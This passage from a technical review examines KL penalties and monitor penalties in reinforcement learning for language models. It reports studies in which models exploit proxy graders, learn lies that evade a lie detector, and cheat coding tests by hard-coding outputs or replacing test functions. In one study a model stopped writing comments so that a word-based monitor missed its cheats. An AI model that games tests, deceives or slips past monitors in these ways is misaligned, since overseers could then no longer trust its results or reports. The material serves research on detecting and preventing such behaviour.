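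The threshold needs tuning too. Of five values from 0.001 to 0.0000001, the middle three worked well and the two extremes gave slower improvement. A high threshold probably rules out acceptable tokens, and a low one presumably lets too many bad ones through. The method can only help with the proxy's errors on unfamiliar text. If the proxy learned the wrong preferences from its training data, optimizing against it would still train the model toward those preferences.

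### Why a reset can beat a smaller β

A change that takes less compute is to keep the KL penalty but periodically replace its reference model with the current model. After each of these reference resets, the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They measured how often the gold model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary. Trained using GRPO with a tuned, fixed KL penalty, a 1-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family won 62% of comparisons. With resets it won 78%, more than a Pythia model nearly three times its size won without them. Resets also helped that larger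 model and a small model from the Qwen family, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did equally well with or without them.

This gain would not occur if training reached the exact solution. In that solution, one round at weight β multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, and then normalises. If the result becomes the new reference, a second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the total factor is exp(k·r/β), the same as for a single round at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore produce the same model as one round at β = 0.06.

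Ackermann and colleagues ran almost this comparison. After 1,200 steps the two settings had reached similar proxy rewards, roughly as the formula predicts. But gold reward was significantly higher with resets, and no fixed β that they tried matched the resets when gold reward was plotted against KL divergence. Two models can reach the same proxy reward in different ways, and a network that has not reached the exact optimum can end up as either one, so the result depends on the path training takes as well as on the objective.

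Their explanation is that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a slight change to the model loses the reward, whereas good behaviour survives small changes. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, as did the reward's sensitivity to small random parameter changes and the proxy's error on the model's current responses. Resetting at that point anchors the next round in a region where the proxy is fairly accurate. Using a smaller β from the start loosens the tie to the original model but doesn't move the anchor to that region.

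A further test supports the explanation about the anchor. The researchers kept the original reference and lowered β to β/2, β/3 and so on at the steps where resets would have happened. This did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. The explanation about sharp peaks has weaker support. The measurements show only a correlation between a small gradient norm and an accurate proxy, and the accompanying proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete words. The researchers also acknowledge that a reward can have a broad peak in the wrong place.

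They also tried to produce flatness directly through gradient regularization, which drops the KL penalty and subtracts γ times the squared gradient norm from the objective, where γ is a weight like λ or β. To estimate the effect with less compute, they calculate the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, calculate the gradient again and use the difference. In a small sweep with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, win rates were 49%, 58%, 56% and 48% as γ rose from 0.0003 to 0.01. Intermediate values seemed to work best, though each value had only one run.

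For a broader comparison, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, served as the gold model, both supplying the preference labels and later judging the results. The figures are win rates against reference responses.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
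| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets no longer had an advantage here, and at 3 billion parameters they did worse than an ordinary KL penalty. When the researchers repeated the whole process for the middle-sized model with two other random seeds, gradient regularization again performed best, but resets did better with the most accurate proxy. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the task and the proxy.

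The table is also relevant to the claim that a KL penalty works only as a form of early stopping. All of these runs used early stopping based on win rate during training. If the penalty did nothing more, the unpenalised runs should have matched the penalised ones, but they fell short by 4 to 9 percentage points. The researchers do not conclude from this that the penalty does more, and the comparison is not a clean test because their algorithm and settings differ from Gao's. It does suggest the warning about hyperparameters was warranted.

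The gap was larger in another experiment, where the proxy was easy to exploit. A small language model graded answers to school mathematics problems whose correct answers the researchers knew. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5% of the problems before training. When trained without a penalty, it learned to exploit the grader and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In similar runs with a smaller model, accuracy without a penalty peaked early, so stopping earlier might have recovered some of the difference.

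### Honesty under a lie detector

Gold reward is a broad measure of quality. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examined one target property, whether a model tells the truth when its training rewards undetected lies.

The researchers built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the language model processes an answer. They then used the detector to help label most of the rest. They assumed that cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, in which case a more careful and expensive labeller reviews the answer. They represented this with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie,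 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The simulated labellers therefore chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time and seldom chose a detected one.

The researchers trained a reward model on these choices to serve as the proxy, then trained the language model against it using GRPO with a KL penalty. They did not use the detector after the labelling. To measure honesty, they had GPT-4o check the trained models' answers to new questions against the background facts. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with human judgments 91% of the time.

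The effect of β depended on the detector. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of responses were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. When it caught about 91% of lies, deception changed much less with β. With β held at 0.1, deception passed 85% once the detector became weak enough. The switch to high deception came at a detection rate between 60% and 75%, depending on the reward model.

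The rewards help explain why detection matters so much. An undetected lie earns 2 and a detected one earns −1, so if a detector catches a fraction t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. That is −0.04 when t is 0.68 and −0.73 when t is 0.91, compared with 1 for the truth. With either detector, lying earns more than telling the truth only if training finds the kinds of lies that escape detection, and for that the reward model must have learned to tell them apart from the rest.

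A better detector leaves fewer such lies in the training data, 9% of deceptive answers instead of 32%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this is why the stronger detector produced honest models even at low β, but they doubt that it is the full explanation. In one variant, when the detection rate was lowered from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while deception rose from about 25% to 90%.

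Models trained with DPO were more honest. Their deception rate stayed below 25% with realistic detectors, and varying β made no significant difference. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones, so the model has less chance to discover which lies the detector misses. However, the sweep over β for DPO used only a detector that caught about 90% of lies, close to the setting in which β also mattered little for GRPO. It does not show whether β would matter as little for DPO with a weak detector.

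The study did not measure task success, because its examples have no score for how useful an answer is. Cundy and Gleave informally observe that answers at β = 0.1 were more varied and fluent than those at very low β. The results therefore show more honesty at higher β, but not how much useful learning a developer would give up to get it.

### Why β mattered more for honesty

Gao and colleagues compared gold reward at equal KL divergence and found that β set only the stopping point. In the lie-detector study, Cundy and Gleave compared deception at different values of β and found that β determined whether the model was honest. These results may be compatible, because a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference and so could have prevented deception simply by stopping the model's move towards lying early. Testing this would require stopping a low-β run at the KL divergence where a high-β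 run settles and comparing how often the two models lie. Neither paper reports such a test, and the explanations that follow are conjecture.

The most important difference is probably the reference model. In the lie-detector study, the reference had been trained on the labellers' preferred answers but still seldom lied, so a policy that stayed close to it was honest too. Gao's reference could still improve on the gold reward, and staying close to it gave up some of that improvement. This would explain why gold reward peaks at an intermediate distance from the reference while honesty is best at the largest β.

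In the exact KL-penalised solution, a given β can protect honesty much less if the reference model often lies. Suppose a model either tells the truth or tells a lie that escapes detection, and the lie earns one more point of reward. If the reference lies 1% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 lies 2.7% of the time. If the reference lies 40% of the time, the optimum at the same β lies 64% of the time. Raising β lowers the rate only towards the reference's own rate, because the penalty never makes the best-rewarded kind of response rarer than it was in the reference.

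The kind of errors the proxy makes may also have contributed. Gold reward is an average over many aspects of a response, so it can decline gradually. A lie in this dataset is close to all or nothing, and once training finds a kind of lie that reliably earns 2 points instead of 1, the model can use it on nearly every question. A modest change in β can then cause a large change in behaviour, because the exact solution is exponential in 1/β. Limited exploration could make the change even more abrupt, if a strong penalty keeps the model from ever sampling the higher-scoring lies.

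The values of β do not carry over from one study to another. Cundy and Gleave calculated KL over a whole response and counted it as part of the return, while Ackermann and colleagues added their penalty to the loss. The reward scales also differed. The threshold near 0.05 is specific to one dataset, one reward model and one way of computing the penalty. Cundy and Gleave also question whether developers of the largest models could use a penalty this strong, because training for reasoning has moved towards ever smaller values of β.

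## KL penalty sweeps in reasoning training and fine-tuning

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. Without a learned reward model to exploit, the main reason for a KL penalty in the experiments above largely disappears, and developers have lowered β accordingly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used β = 0.001, and DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty at all. According to Shah and colleagues, dropping the penalty lets the model explore more freely and saves the memory that a reference model takes up. Another argument is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

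### Accuracy as β rises

The sweep by Shah and colleagues supports a low β. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with three seeds for the final evaluations. With both methods of computing the penalty that kept training stable, accuracy fell as β rose, on mathematics and also on college science questions outside the training data. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and it did better with no penalty than with β = 0.1.

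In those runs, each update used responses that the current model had just written. Large training runs are often asynchronous. Some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from a slightly outdated version. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model this way on arithmetic puzzles, training became unstable without a penalty, and β = 0.005 kept it stable.

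Short runs can also miss a later decline. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, peaked at 37%. With further training, reward on the training problems kept rising but AIME accuracy fell. The same kind of answer check graded both, so a flawed grader is an unlikely cause. The researchers think the model over-learned solution patterns that work on the training problems but fail on others.

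They then resumed training from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, with that checkpoint as the reference. At values up to 0.1, accuracy improved briefly and then collapsed, so the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1.0, accuracy neither collapsed nor improved. A second KL estimator gave the same pattern. The AIME has only 30 problems and the researchers don't report how many seeds they used for the sweep, so small differences between curves mean little. They also tested nothing between 0.1 and 1.0, where the penalty might prevent collapse while still allowing some improvement.

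Huang and colleagues blame the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own outputs, so it does little to stop the model from dropping outputs that the reference often produced. Suppose the reference solves a problem by four methods equally often, and the trained model uses only one of them. Reverse KL is then ln 4, or about 1.4, while forward KL, which averages over the reference's outputs, is infinite. After 100 steps of resumed training, a higher β had reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much less.

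The exact KL-penalised solution would preserve this variety, so if the model is dropping good methods, imperfect optimization is probably responsible.

To address this, the researchers replaced the penalty with one correct response per problem, written by the reference checkpoint and added to the training data, and optimized a mixture of the current model and the reference. AIME accuracy reached 43% after 200 more steps, so the model could still improve beyond the point where it had stagnated at β = 1.0. The researchers chose the final checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, which biases that figure upward, but scores on the 2025 AIME and another competition set also rose, by about 3 and 7 points.

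### The case for a very small penalty

The strongest argument for keeping a penalty comes from a much longer run. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with a KL weight of β = 0.0001. They were worried about a collapse in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. When entropy collapses, the responses in a group become nearly identical and GRPO has little to learn from.

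In a comparison of training settings, entropy fell sharply without a KL penalty and more slowly with a penalty weight of β = 0.0001. An entropy bonus also slowed the fall, as did a DAPO technique that lets unlikely words gain probability faster. The final recipe combined the penalty with the DAPO technique. The finished model scored 14.7% higher than its starting point on mathematics and 13.9% higher on coding, but there was no equally long run without a penalty, so these gains do not show how much the penalty contributed.

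The penalty also did not keep training stable by itself. When the researchers extended the first of their eight successive runs, coding scores dropped sharply. They restored progress by resetting the reference model and the optimizer's internal state. This fits ARMOR's finding that a small penalty delays a decline but does not prevent it.

*Scaling Up RL* suggests that the case for β = 0 applies mainly to base models, which have not yet learned to write out their reasoning, whereas its own model already had. Shah and colleagues' results don't fully fit this explanation, because two of their models had already been through instruction training and still did better with a weaker penalty or none. But the smallest non-zero β in their main sweep was 0.05, 500 times NVIDIA's 0.0001, so their penalty could reduce accuracy while NVIDIA's barely affects it and preserves some variety.

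### The same β with different estimators

Comparing β across papers is also risky because the effect of β depends on the choice of KL estimator. The simple log-ratio estimate is called K1. A common alternative, K3, is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. K1 is 0.59 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no", while K3 is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no". Weighted by how often the trained model produces each word, both average 0.37, which is the true KL divergence.

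Their gradients differ, however, because training treats the estimate as a fixed score for the response when it is part of the reward, but differentiates the estimate itself when it is part of the loss. The middle column below gives the resulting average pull on the log odds of "yes" in this example, where positive numbers are pulls towards the reference. The right-hand column summarises what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models.

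| Estimator and placement | Pull towards the reference | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 (correct) | Stable, highest accuracy |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable, lower accuracy |

Because the sign is negative, K3 in the reward pushes the model away from the reference. "No" has become rare, so K3 penalizes it heavily, and training makes it rarer still. The researchers attribute the collapse to bias and high variance in general, but this mechanism would explain why no β prevented it.

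GRPO's standard form puts K3, an estimator of the KL divergence, directly in the loss. In the example, this pulls the trained model toward the reference model twice as strongly as it should, and the gap widens as the trained model grows more certain. If the trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.999, the correct pull is 0.007 and the pull from K3 is 0.50, about 70 times as strong. The effective penalty at a given β can therefore be far stronger than intended.

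This may account for some of the accuracy difference between the two stable forms. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the advantages were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient of K1 in the reward. But a stronger pull toward the reference at the same nominal β should also lower accuracy, since accuracy fell as β increased in both forms. Comparing the two forms at equal divergence from the reference would help separate these explanations.

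The algebra also complicates ARMOR's explanation of why accuracy collapsed. Huang and colleagues blame reverse KL, but training in their main sweep did not simply minimise it. That sweep used K3 in the loss, which has the gradient of forward KL at each word, measured along text the trained model writes. Accuracy also collapsed with their second estimator, which does have the reverse-KL gradient, so the direction of the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

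### Constant and decaying penalties

If a penalty helps early and hinders later, a developer can lower β during training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *KDRL* with a penalty that pulls a 1.5-billion-parameter student towards a stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher. A higher β therefore makes the student imitate the teacher more, rather than holding it near its starting point.

With a constant β of 0.005, responses quickly grew so long that many hit the length limit, and reward suffered. At 0.001, the student made too little use of the teacher. A constant β of 0.002 worked better than either. The researchers also tried lowering β steadily from 0.005 to 0.001 over the first 80 of 280 steps. The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

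| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before this stage of training | 51.4 |
| Reward only | 54.6 |
| Teacher only | 56.1 |
| Both, constant β = 0.002 | 56.8 |
| Both, decaying β | 57.2 |

The decaying schedule beat the constant one on five of the six benchmarks, but by only 0.4 points on average and without error bars, so the gap could be chance. If it is real, the total amount of imitation probably doesn't fully explain it, because the decaying schedule's β averaged about 0.0016 over the run, between two of the constant values tested. Imitation may help most early on, when the student has much to learn from the teacher, and hold the student back later.

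Xu and colleagues also found that training collapsed when they put the teacher term in the reward, the placement that worked best for Shah and colleagues. The difference is probably due to scale, because Xu and colleagues summed the log ratios over a whole response before GRPO normalised the total. For a 10,000-token response with an average log ratio of 0.1, the deduction at β = 0.002 would be 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer.

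*RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to turn questions into database queries, using a decaying KL penalty towards the starting model. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. Compared with β = 0 throughout, this schedule raised accuracy by 2.09 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers out of 1,534. Without a penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 and accuracy stalled after about 40 steps. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20 and the model kept improving past step 100.

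This comparison is evidence for an early penalty but not for decay, because it had no run with a constant non-zero β. It also tested only one configuration of each kind. In ARMOR, accuracy declined late in training. This schedule has no KL penalty left at that stage, which is some reason for caution about reducing β to zero. An adaptive controller, which adjusts β to keep the measured divergence near a target, is another way to vary the penalty.

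### Protecting existing behaviour during fine-tuning

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured how well a KL penalty preserves a finished model's other behaviour when the model learns a new skill. They taught mathematics or programming to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written answers. They then compared the fine-tuned models with the originals on tests of refusal, truthfulness, flattery, bias, willingness to accept correction and other behaviour. Each setting had one seed.

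| β | Average change in score | Clearly changed | Clearly within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

The counts are out of 112 comparisons, and the rest were inconclusive. Average drift fell steadily as β increased, but β had to reach 0.5 to halve it, and β = 0.05 did not reduce the number of clear changes. Individual measures did not always change steadily with β.

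Reducing drift does not necessarily improve behaviour, because a penalty towards the original model reverses improvements as well as declines. Across all four models in the wider study, fine-tuning without the penalty improved 28 of 60 scores and worsened 30. Elcock and colleagues do not report task accuracy for each β, so the sweep does not show how much mathematics or programming the models failed to learn because of the penalty.

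The training method seems to have mattered more than the KL weight. Reinforcement learning with GRPO at β = 0.005 changed scores by an average of 1.5 points across the four models, compared with 5.0 points for fine-tuning without a penalty. The researchers found that even penalised fine-tuning preserved behaviour less well than reinforcement learning did. The reinforcement learning runs used a learning rate two to four times lower, which may explain part of the gap.

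A KL penalty on the training examples resists the new answers the developer wants the model to learn. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues instead measured KL on separate examples of behaviour they wanted to preserve. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harmful behaviour spreading to other subjects. Harmful medical advice counted as task success, standing in for any behaviour a developer wants in only one setting. To preserve the model's behaviour on those other subjects, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

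The study compared seven methods by plotting task success against good behaviour on general questions, varying the strength of most methods to trace the trade-off between the two. Mixing the 300 examples into the training data did not protect general behaviour. Giving those examples more weight did protect it, but lowered task success. A KL penalty on the same examples and DPO both achieved better combinations of task success and general behaviour than mixing, but neither removed the trade-off. Longer training with the KL penalty reduced the trade-off further. One plausible reason for the penalty's advantage is that it preserves the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, while ordinary training on an example rewards only the word that appears in it.

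The second experiment trained Gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to confirm users' wrong answers. The KL penalty again looked promising, but a method that removes the part of each update that conflicts with the protected examples did best. This ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals, based on six seeds, were wide.

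The choice of protected examples matters as much as the method. Teaching the model to reject false claims about capital cities did not stop it from confirming wrong divisors. Only protected examples about divisors prevented that. The model can match the protected examples closely while its behaviour elsewhere changes, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

### Why InstructGPT needed pretraining data

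An early pair of sweeps appears to contradict the result that a KL penalty works better than mixing in data. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, reinforcement learning from human preferences made the model worse at some standard tasks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tried two remedies on the 1.3-billion-parameter version: a higher KL coefficient, and a second auxiliary term that kept training the model to predict text from its original pretraining data.

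With a suitable coefficient, the pretraining term restored scores on both tests with little loss of reward, and the developers chose 27.8 for models of all sizes. Raising the KL coefficient to 2.0, 100 times its default, did not fully restore the scores and greatly reduced reward, even though the reference model in that sweep was the original pretrained model, which still had the tested abilities.

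The two studies can be reconciled by looking at which text each term acted on. InstructGPT's KL penalty applied only to responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it did little to directly protect reading comprehension, while the pretraining data covered a very wide range of text. In *Selective Generalization*, the extra data was a few hundred examples, and the KL penalty applied to those same examples. In both cases, the successful term acted on text related to the behaviour at risk. Raising the weight on a term that rarely affects that behaviour mostly lowers task performance.

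### Drift, honesty and intent

KL divergence is averaged over prompts, so a rare but serious change in behaviour may barely raise it. If training changes a model's behaviour on one prompt in 10,000, and the divergence on that prompt is 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. If the sample doesn't include that prompt, the measured change is zero. Tests of specific behaviour are more informative, but only about the behaviour they cover.

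Answer checks are similarly limited, because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution gives full marks even if the written reasoning is invented. Accuracy curves in reasoning training therefore don't show whether the model explains itself honestly. Many of Elcock and colleagues' tests for traits such as power-seeking and resistance to shutdown compare the probabilities a model assigns to two written options. The option it favours may differ from what it would do when it has tools and a task to complete.

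The flattery test in *Selective Generalization* comes closer to measuring honesty. It counts a model's agreement with a false claim only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly, which separates flattery from ignorance. Sweeping the penalty weight and scoring each model on such a test can show whether the penalty makes a model less likely to endorse a false claim it has the knowledge to correct. The test still cannot distinguish a model that agrees out of learned habit from one that agrees to win approval, because both would give the same answers.

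## How large a monitor penalty must be to stop cheating

A monitor penalty reduces cheating only if a detected cheat gets a lower reward than the model would get without cheating. On a problem the model cannot solve, the penalty must therefore bring the cheat's reward below that of an honest failure, not just below that of an honest solution. If a group of responses contains no honest solution, a cheat that keeps half its reward still scores highest in the group, so GRPO makes it more likely.

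Suppose that passing the tests earns 1, failing earns 0, and training subtracts λ times a monitor score between 0 and 1. A cheat then earns 1 − λ·m_cheat and an honest failure earns −λ·m_fail, where m_cheat and m_fail are their average scores. The cheat earns less when

λ > 1 / (m_cheat − m_fail)

The break-even weight is 1 for a perfect monitor, which scores every cheat 1 and every failure 0. It is 2.5 for a monitor that averages 0.6 on cheats and 0.2 on failures. If the two averages are equal, no weight is large enough, because the penalty lowers the rewards for cheating and failing by the same amount.

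A smaller penalty can suffice when the model sometimes solves the problem, because an honest attempt then has a higher expected reward than certain failure. With a perfect monitor and a model that succeeds in half its honest attempts, cheating is no better than an honest attempt once λ reaches 0.5. Wong and colleagues put the expected reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem under a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random. These figures fit how well that monitor suppressed cheating.

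### HackTrace's weight sweep

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested penalty weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 when using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The monitor, HackTrace, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes code. The model could see some of the tests but not edit them, so it cheated by printing the expected outputs or by treating the visible inputs as special cases. GPT-5.4 judged which passing solutions were cheats.

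The prompt elicited this cheating by counting any program that passed the visible tests as a success, including one that recognised the example inputs. Under a neutral prompt, the untrained model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The experiment therefore shows whether a penalty can overcome a prompt and a reward that both favour cheating, but not how often cheating would arise in ordinary training.

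Some runs trained on 200 problems with correct tests. Others trained on a mixed set that also included versions of the same problems whose tests expected a wrong answer, so the model could pass them only by cheating. Every run was scored on the same 60 new problems, all with correct tests. The figures below average the evaluations from step 20 to step 120. The last column is for a rival monitor, a self-report probe, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and reads the model's internal activity at that point.

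| Training problems | λ | Cheating among passes | Honest passes per attempt | Seeds | Cheating with self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 0 | 85.1% | 8.3% | 12 | – |
| Correct tests | 2 | 2.4% | 28.7% | 8 | 15.5% |
| Correct tests | 10 | 4.7% | 28.7% | 11 | 3.8% |
| Mixed | 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% | 12 | – |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 16 | 52.5% |
| Mixed | 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 16 | 38.8% |
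| Mixed | 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 16 | 4.4% |

The rows do not form a single dose-response curve, because the mixed set has no run at λ = 2 and the correct-test set has none at 0.5 or 1, but the threshold is still clear. HackTrace's penalty had almost no effect at 0.5, removed more than half of the cheating at 1, and left little cheating at 2 and 10. Honest passes more than tripled at the high weights, so the model was not just giving up on problems where it used to cheat. An honest pass is not always a correct solution, but the share of attempts that were honest and also passed a set of hidden tests rose from 5% to 6% without a penalty to about 16% to 17% at weights of 2 and 10.

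Three variations gave similar results at λ = 10. A version of HackTrace trained on more complete labels reduced cheating to 1.5% with correct tests and 1.4% with the mixed set. Cheating was 2.8% when the KL weight β was cut from 0.1 to 0.0001, so the low rate did not depend on keeping the model close to its starting point. With Qwen3-14B, a larger model, cheating accounted for 95.9% of passes without a monitor penalty and 4.0% with one.

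### The break-even weight and longer training

In the mixed runs at λ = 0.5, HackTrace gave cheating passes an average score of 0.88 and failures 0.16. The break-even weight, at which the two receive equal reward, is therefore 1/(0.88 − 0.16), or about 1.4. At λ = 0.5, the reward still strongly favored cheating, with 0.56 for a cheating pass and −0.08 for a failure. The self-report probe separated the two less sharply, with scores of 0.69 and 0.16, so its break-even weight is about 1.9.

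These values are rough because they are based on averages and the scores shift as the model changes. At λ = 1, HackTrace's average for failures was only 0.05, which lowers the break-even weight to about 1.2. That weight is still between 1 and 2, which is consistent with the table.

Jiang and colleagues trained six of the HackTrace runs for longer at λ = 1. Between steps 260 and 360, cheating on the held-out problems was 0.0%, with 21.3% honest passes. With the self-report probe at the same weight, cheating made up 50.9% of passes. If λ = 1 is below break-even for both monitors, break-even alone doesn't explain why cheating disappeared with only one of them.

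The penalty may need to be large enough that cheating earns less reward on average than an honest attempt. With HackTrace's average scores at λ = 1, the reward is 0.11 for a cheat, 0.99 for an honest solution and −0.05 for a failure, so an honest attempt is the better choice once about 15% of them pass. With the self-report probe, a cheat still receives 0.33, which raises that threshold to about 43%. The models trained with HackTrace passed honestly in 21% to 29% of attempts during the longer runs, above the HackTrace threshold but below the one for the probe. Jiang and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it ignores variation between problems. It also implies that cheating still had a slight advantage on the training problems with wrong tests. The held-out set had no such problems, so a score of zero there does not show that the model had stopped cheating on them.

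The break-even calculation does not explain why, at λ = 0.5, HackTrace did worse than the self-report probe even though it took more reward from each cheat. The gap in the table is hard to attribute to chance, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 49.7 percentage points. It persisted in longer runs, where cheating between steps 140 and 240 was 94.8% with HackTrace and 40.9% with the probe, although only five seeds of each continued and the probe's results varied enormously. Both weights are far below break-even, so both penalties would be expected to fail, but Jiang and colleagues do not explain why the stronger one failed more completely.

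A large weight can also fail to stop cheating if training lowers the scores of cheats. Jiang and colleagues tried a detector that judges code by its words and word pairs, again at λ = 10. By step 240 the model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheats, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing training responses. The detector scored 339 of 344 cheats below 0.5. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, would have flagged 96% of them. As m_cheat falls toward m_fail, the break-even weight grows without limit, so a developer has to keep measuring both scores on the model's current responses. The scores of honest solutions matter too, because a heavy penalty on false alarms can give a correct answer a lower reward than a failed one.

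### Cancelling or reversing a cheat's reward

Penalties can also come from a reliable check, such as a full test suite, that takes too many resources to run on every response. A developer can use it to audit only some of the responses that pass a less demanding check. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which of these responses to audit and what reward to give a cheat that an audit catches.

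Most of the experiments used Wong's coding environment, where the model can cheat by replacing the test function. A response that passes gets a reward of 3.5, and one that compiles but fails gets 0.5. The obvious reward for a caught cheat is also 0.5, since the response failed. This removes the gain from cheating, but it may not teach the model to stop.

In an unaudited group of 16 responses with 4 cheats and 12 honest failures, each cheat has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56, so training makes cheating more common. (Li and colleagues divide by 15 instead of 16 when computing the variance, so these advantages are slightly smaller than the earlier formula would give.) If an audit catches all four cheats and gives them a reward of 0.5, the same as the failures, the group has no effect on training. Training still reinforces cheats in unaudited groups.

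To push the model away from cheating, the caught cheats must earn less than the failures. Li and colleagues reflect the reward about the failure reward, so that a cheat falls as far below a failure as it used to stand above it:

reflected reward = 2 · (failure reward) − (passing reward)

Here that is 2 · 0.5 − 3.5, or −2.5. Each cheat's advantage becomes −1.68 and each failure's becomes +0.56, which are the original advantages with their signs reversed.

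Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the cheat's advantage in this group depends only on whether its reward is above or below 0.5, not on the exact size of the penalty. A caught cheat that earned −0.25 would also have an advantage of −1.68, and one that earned 2.0 would keep its original +1.68 despite losing half of its gain. Consistent with this, a single run with a penalty reward of −0.25 also suppressed cheating.

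Reflecting the reward reduced cheating far more than cancelling it did. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passing responses at each step, cheating made up 46.4% of responses in the last ten steps with cancelling and 0.04% with reflecting, in a single run of each. When they audited every passing response, cancelling left cheating at 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% in three seeds, and reflecting eliminated it in all three.

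Cancellation falls short even with full audits, partly because some responses solve the problem and also replace the test function. These responses count as correct and keep their full reward, so training continues to reinforce replacing the test function. Up to 43% of late responses still replaced it under cancellation, compared with at most 0.12% under reflection.

### Why GRPO caps the penalty

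GRPO's normalisation limits how much a developer can compensate for missed cheats by heavily punishing the few that audits catch, because an extreme penalty also inflates the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16, as one response's reward falls without limit, its advantage approaches −15/√16, or −3.75. The advantage of every other response approaches 1/√16, or +0.25, whatever that response did.

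The table applies Li and colleagues' formula to the same group of 4 cheats and 12 failures, but here an audit catches only one cheat.

| Reward for the caught cheat | Caught cheat's advantage | Each uncaught cheat | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no penalty) | +1.68 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.47 | +2.02 | −0.47 |
| −2.5 | −2.25 | +1.75 | −0.25 |
| −11.5 | −3.50 | +0.95 | +0.06 |
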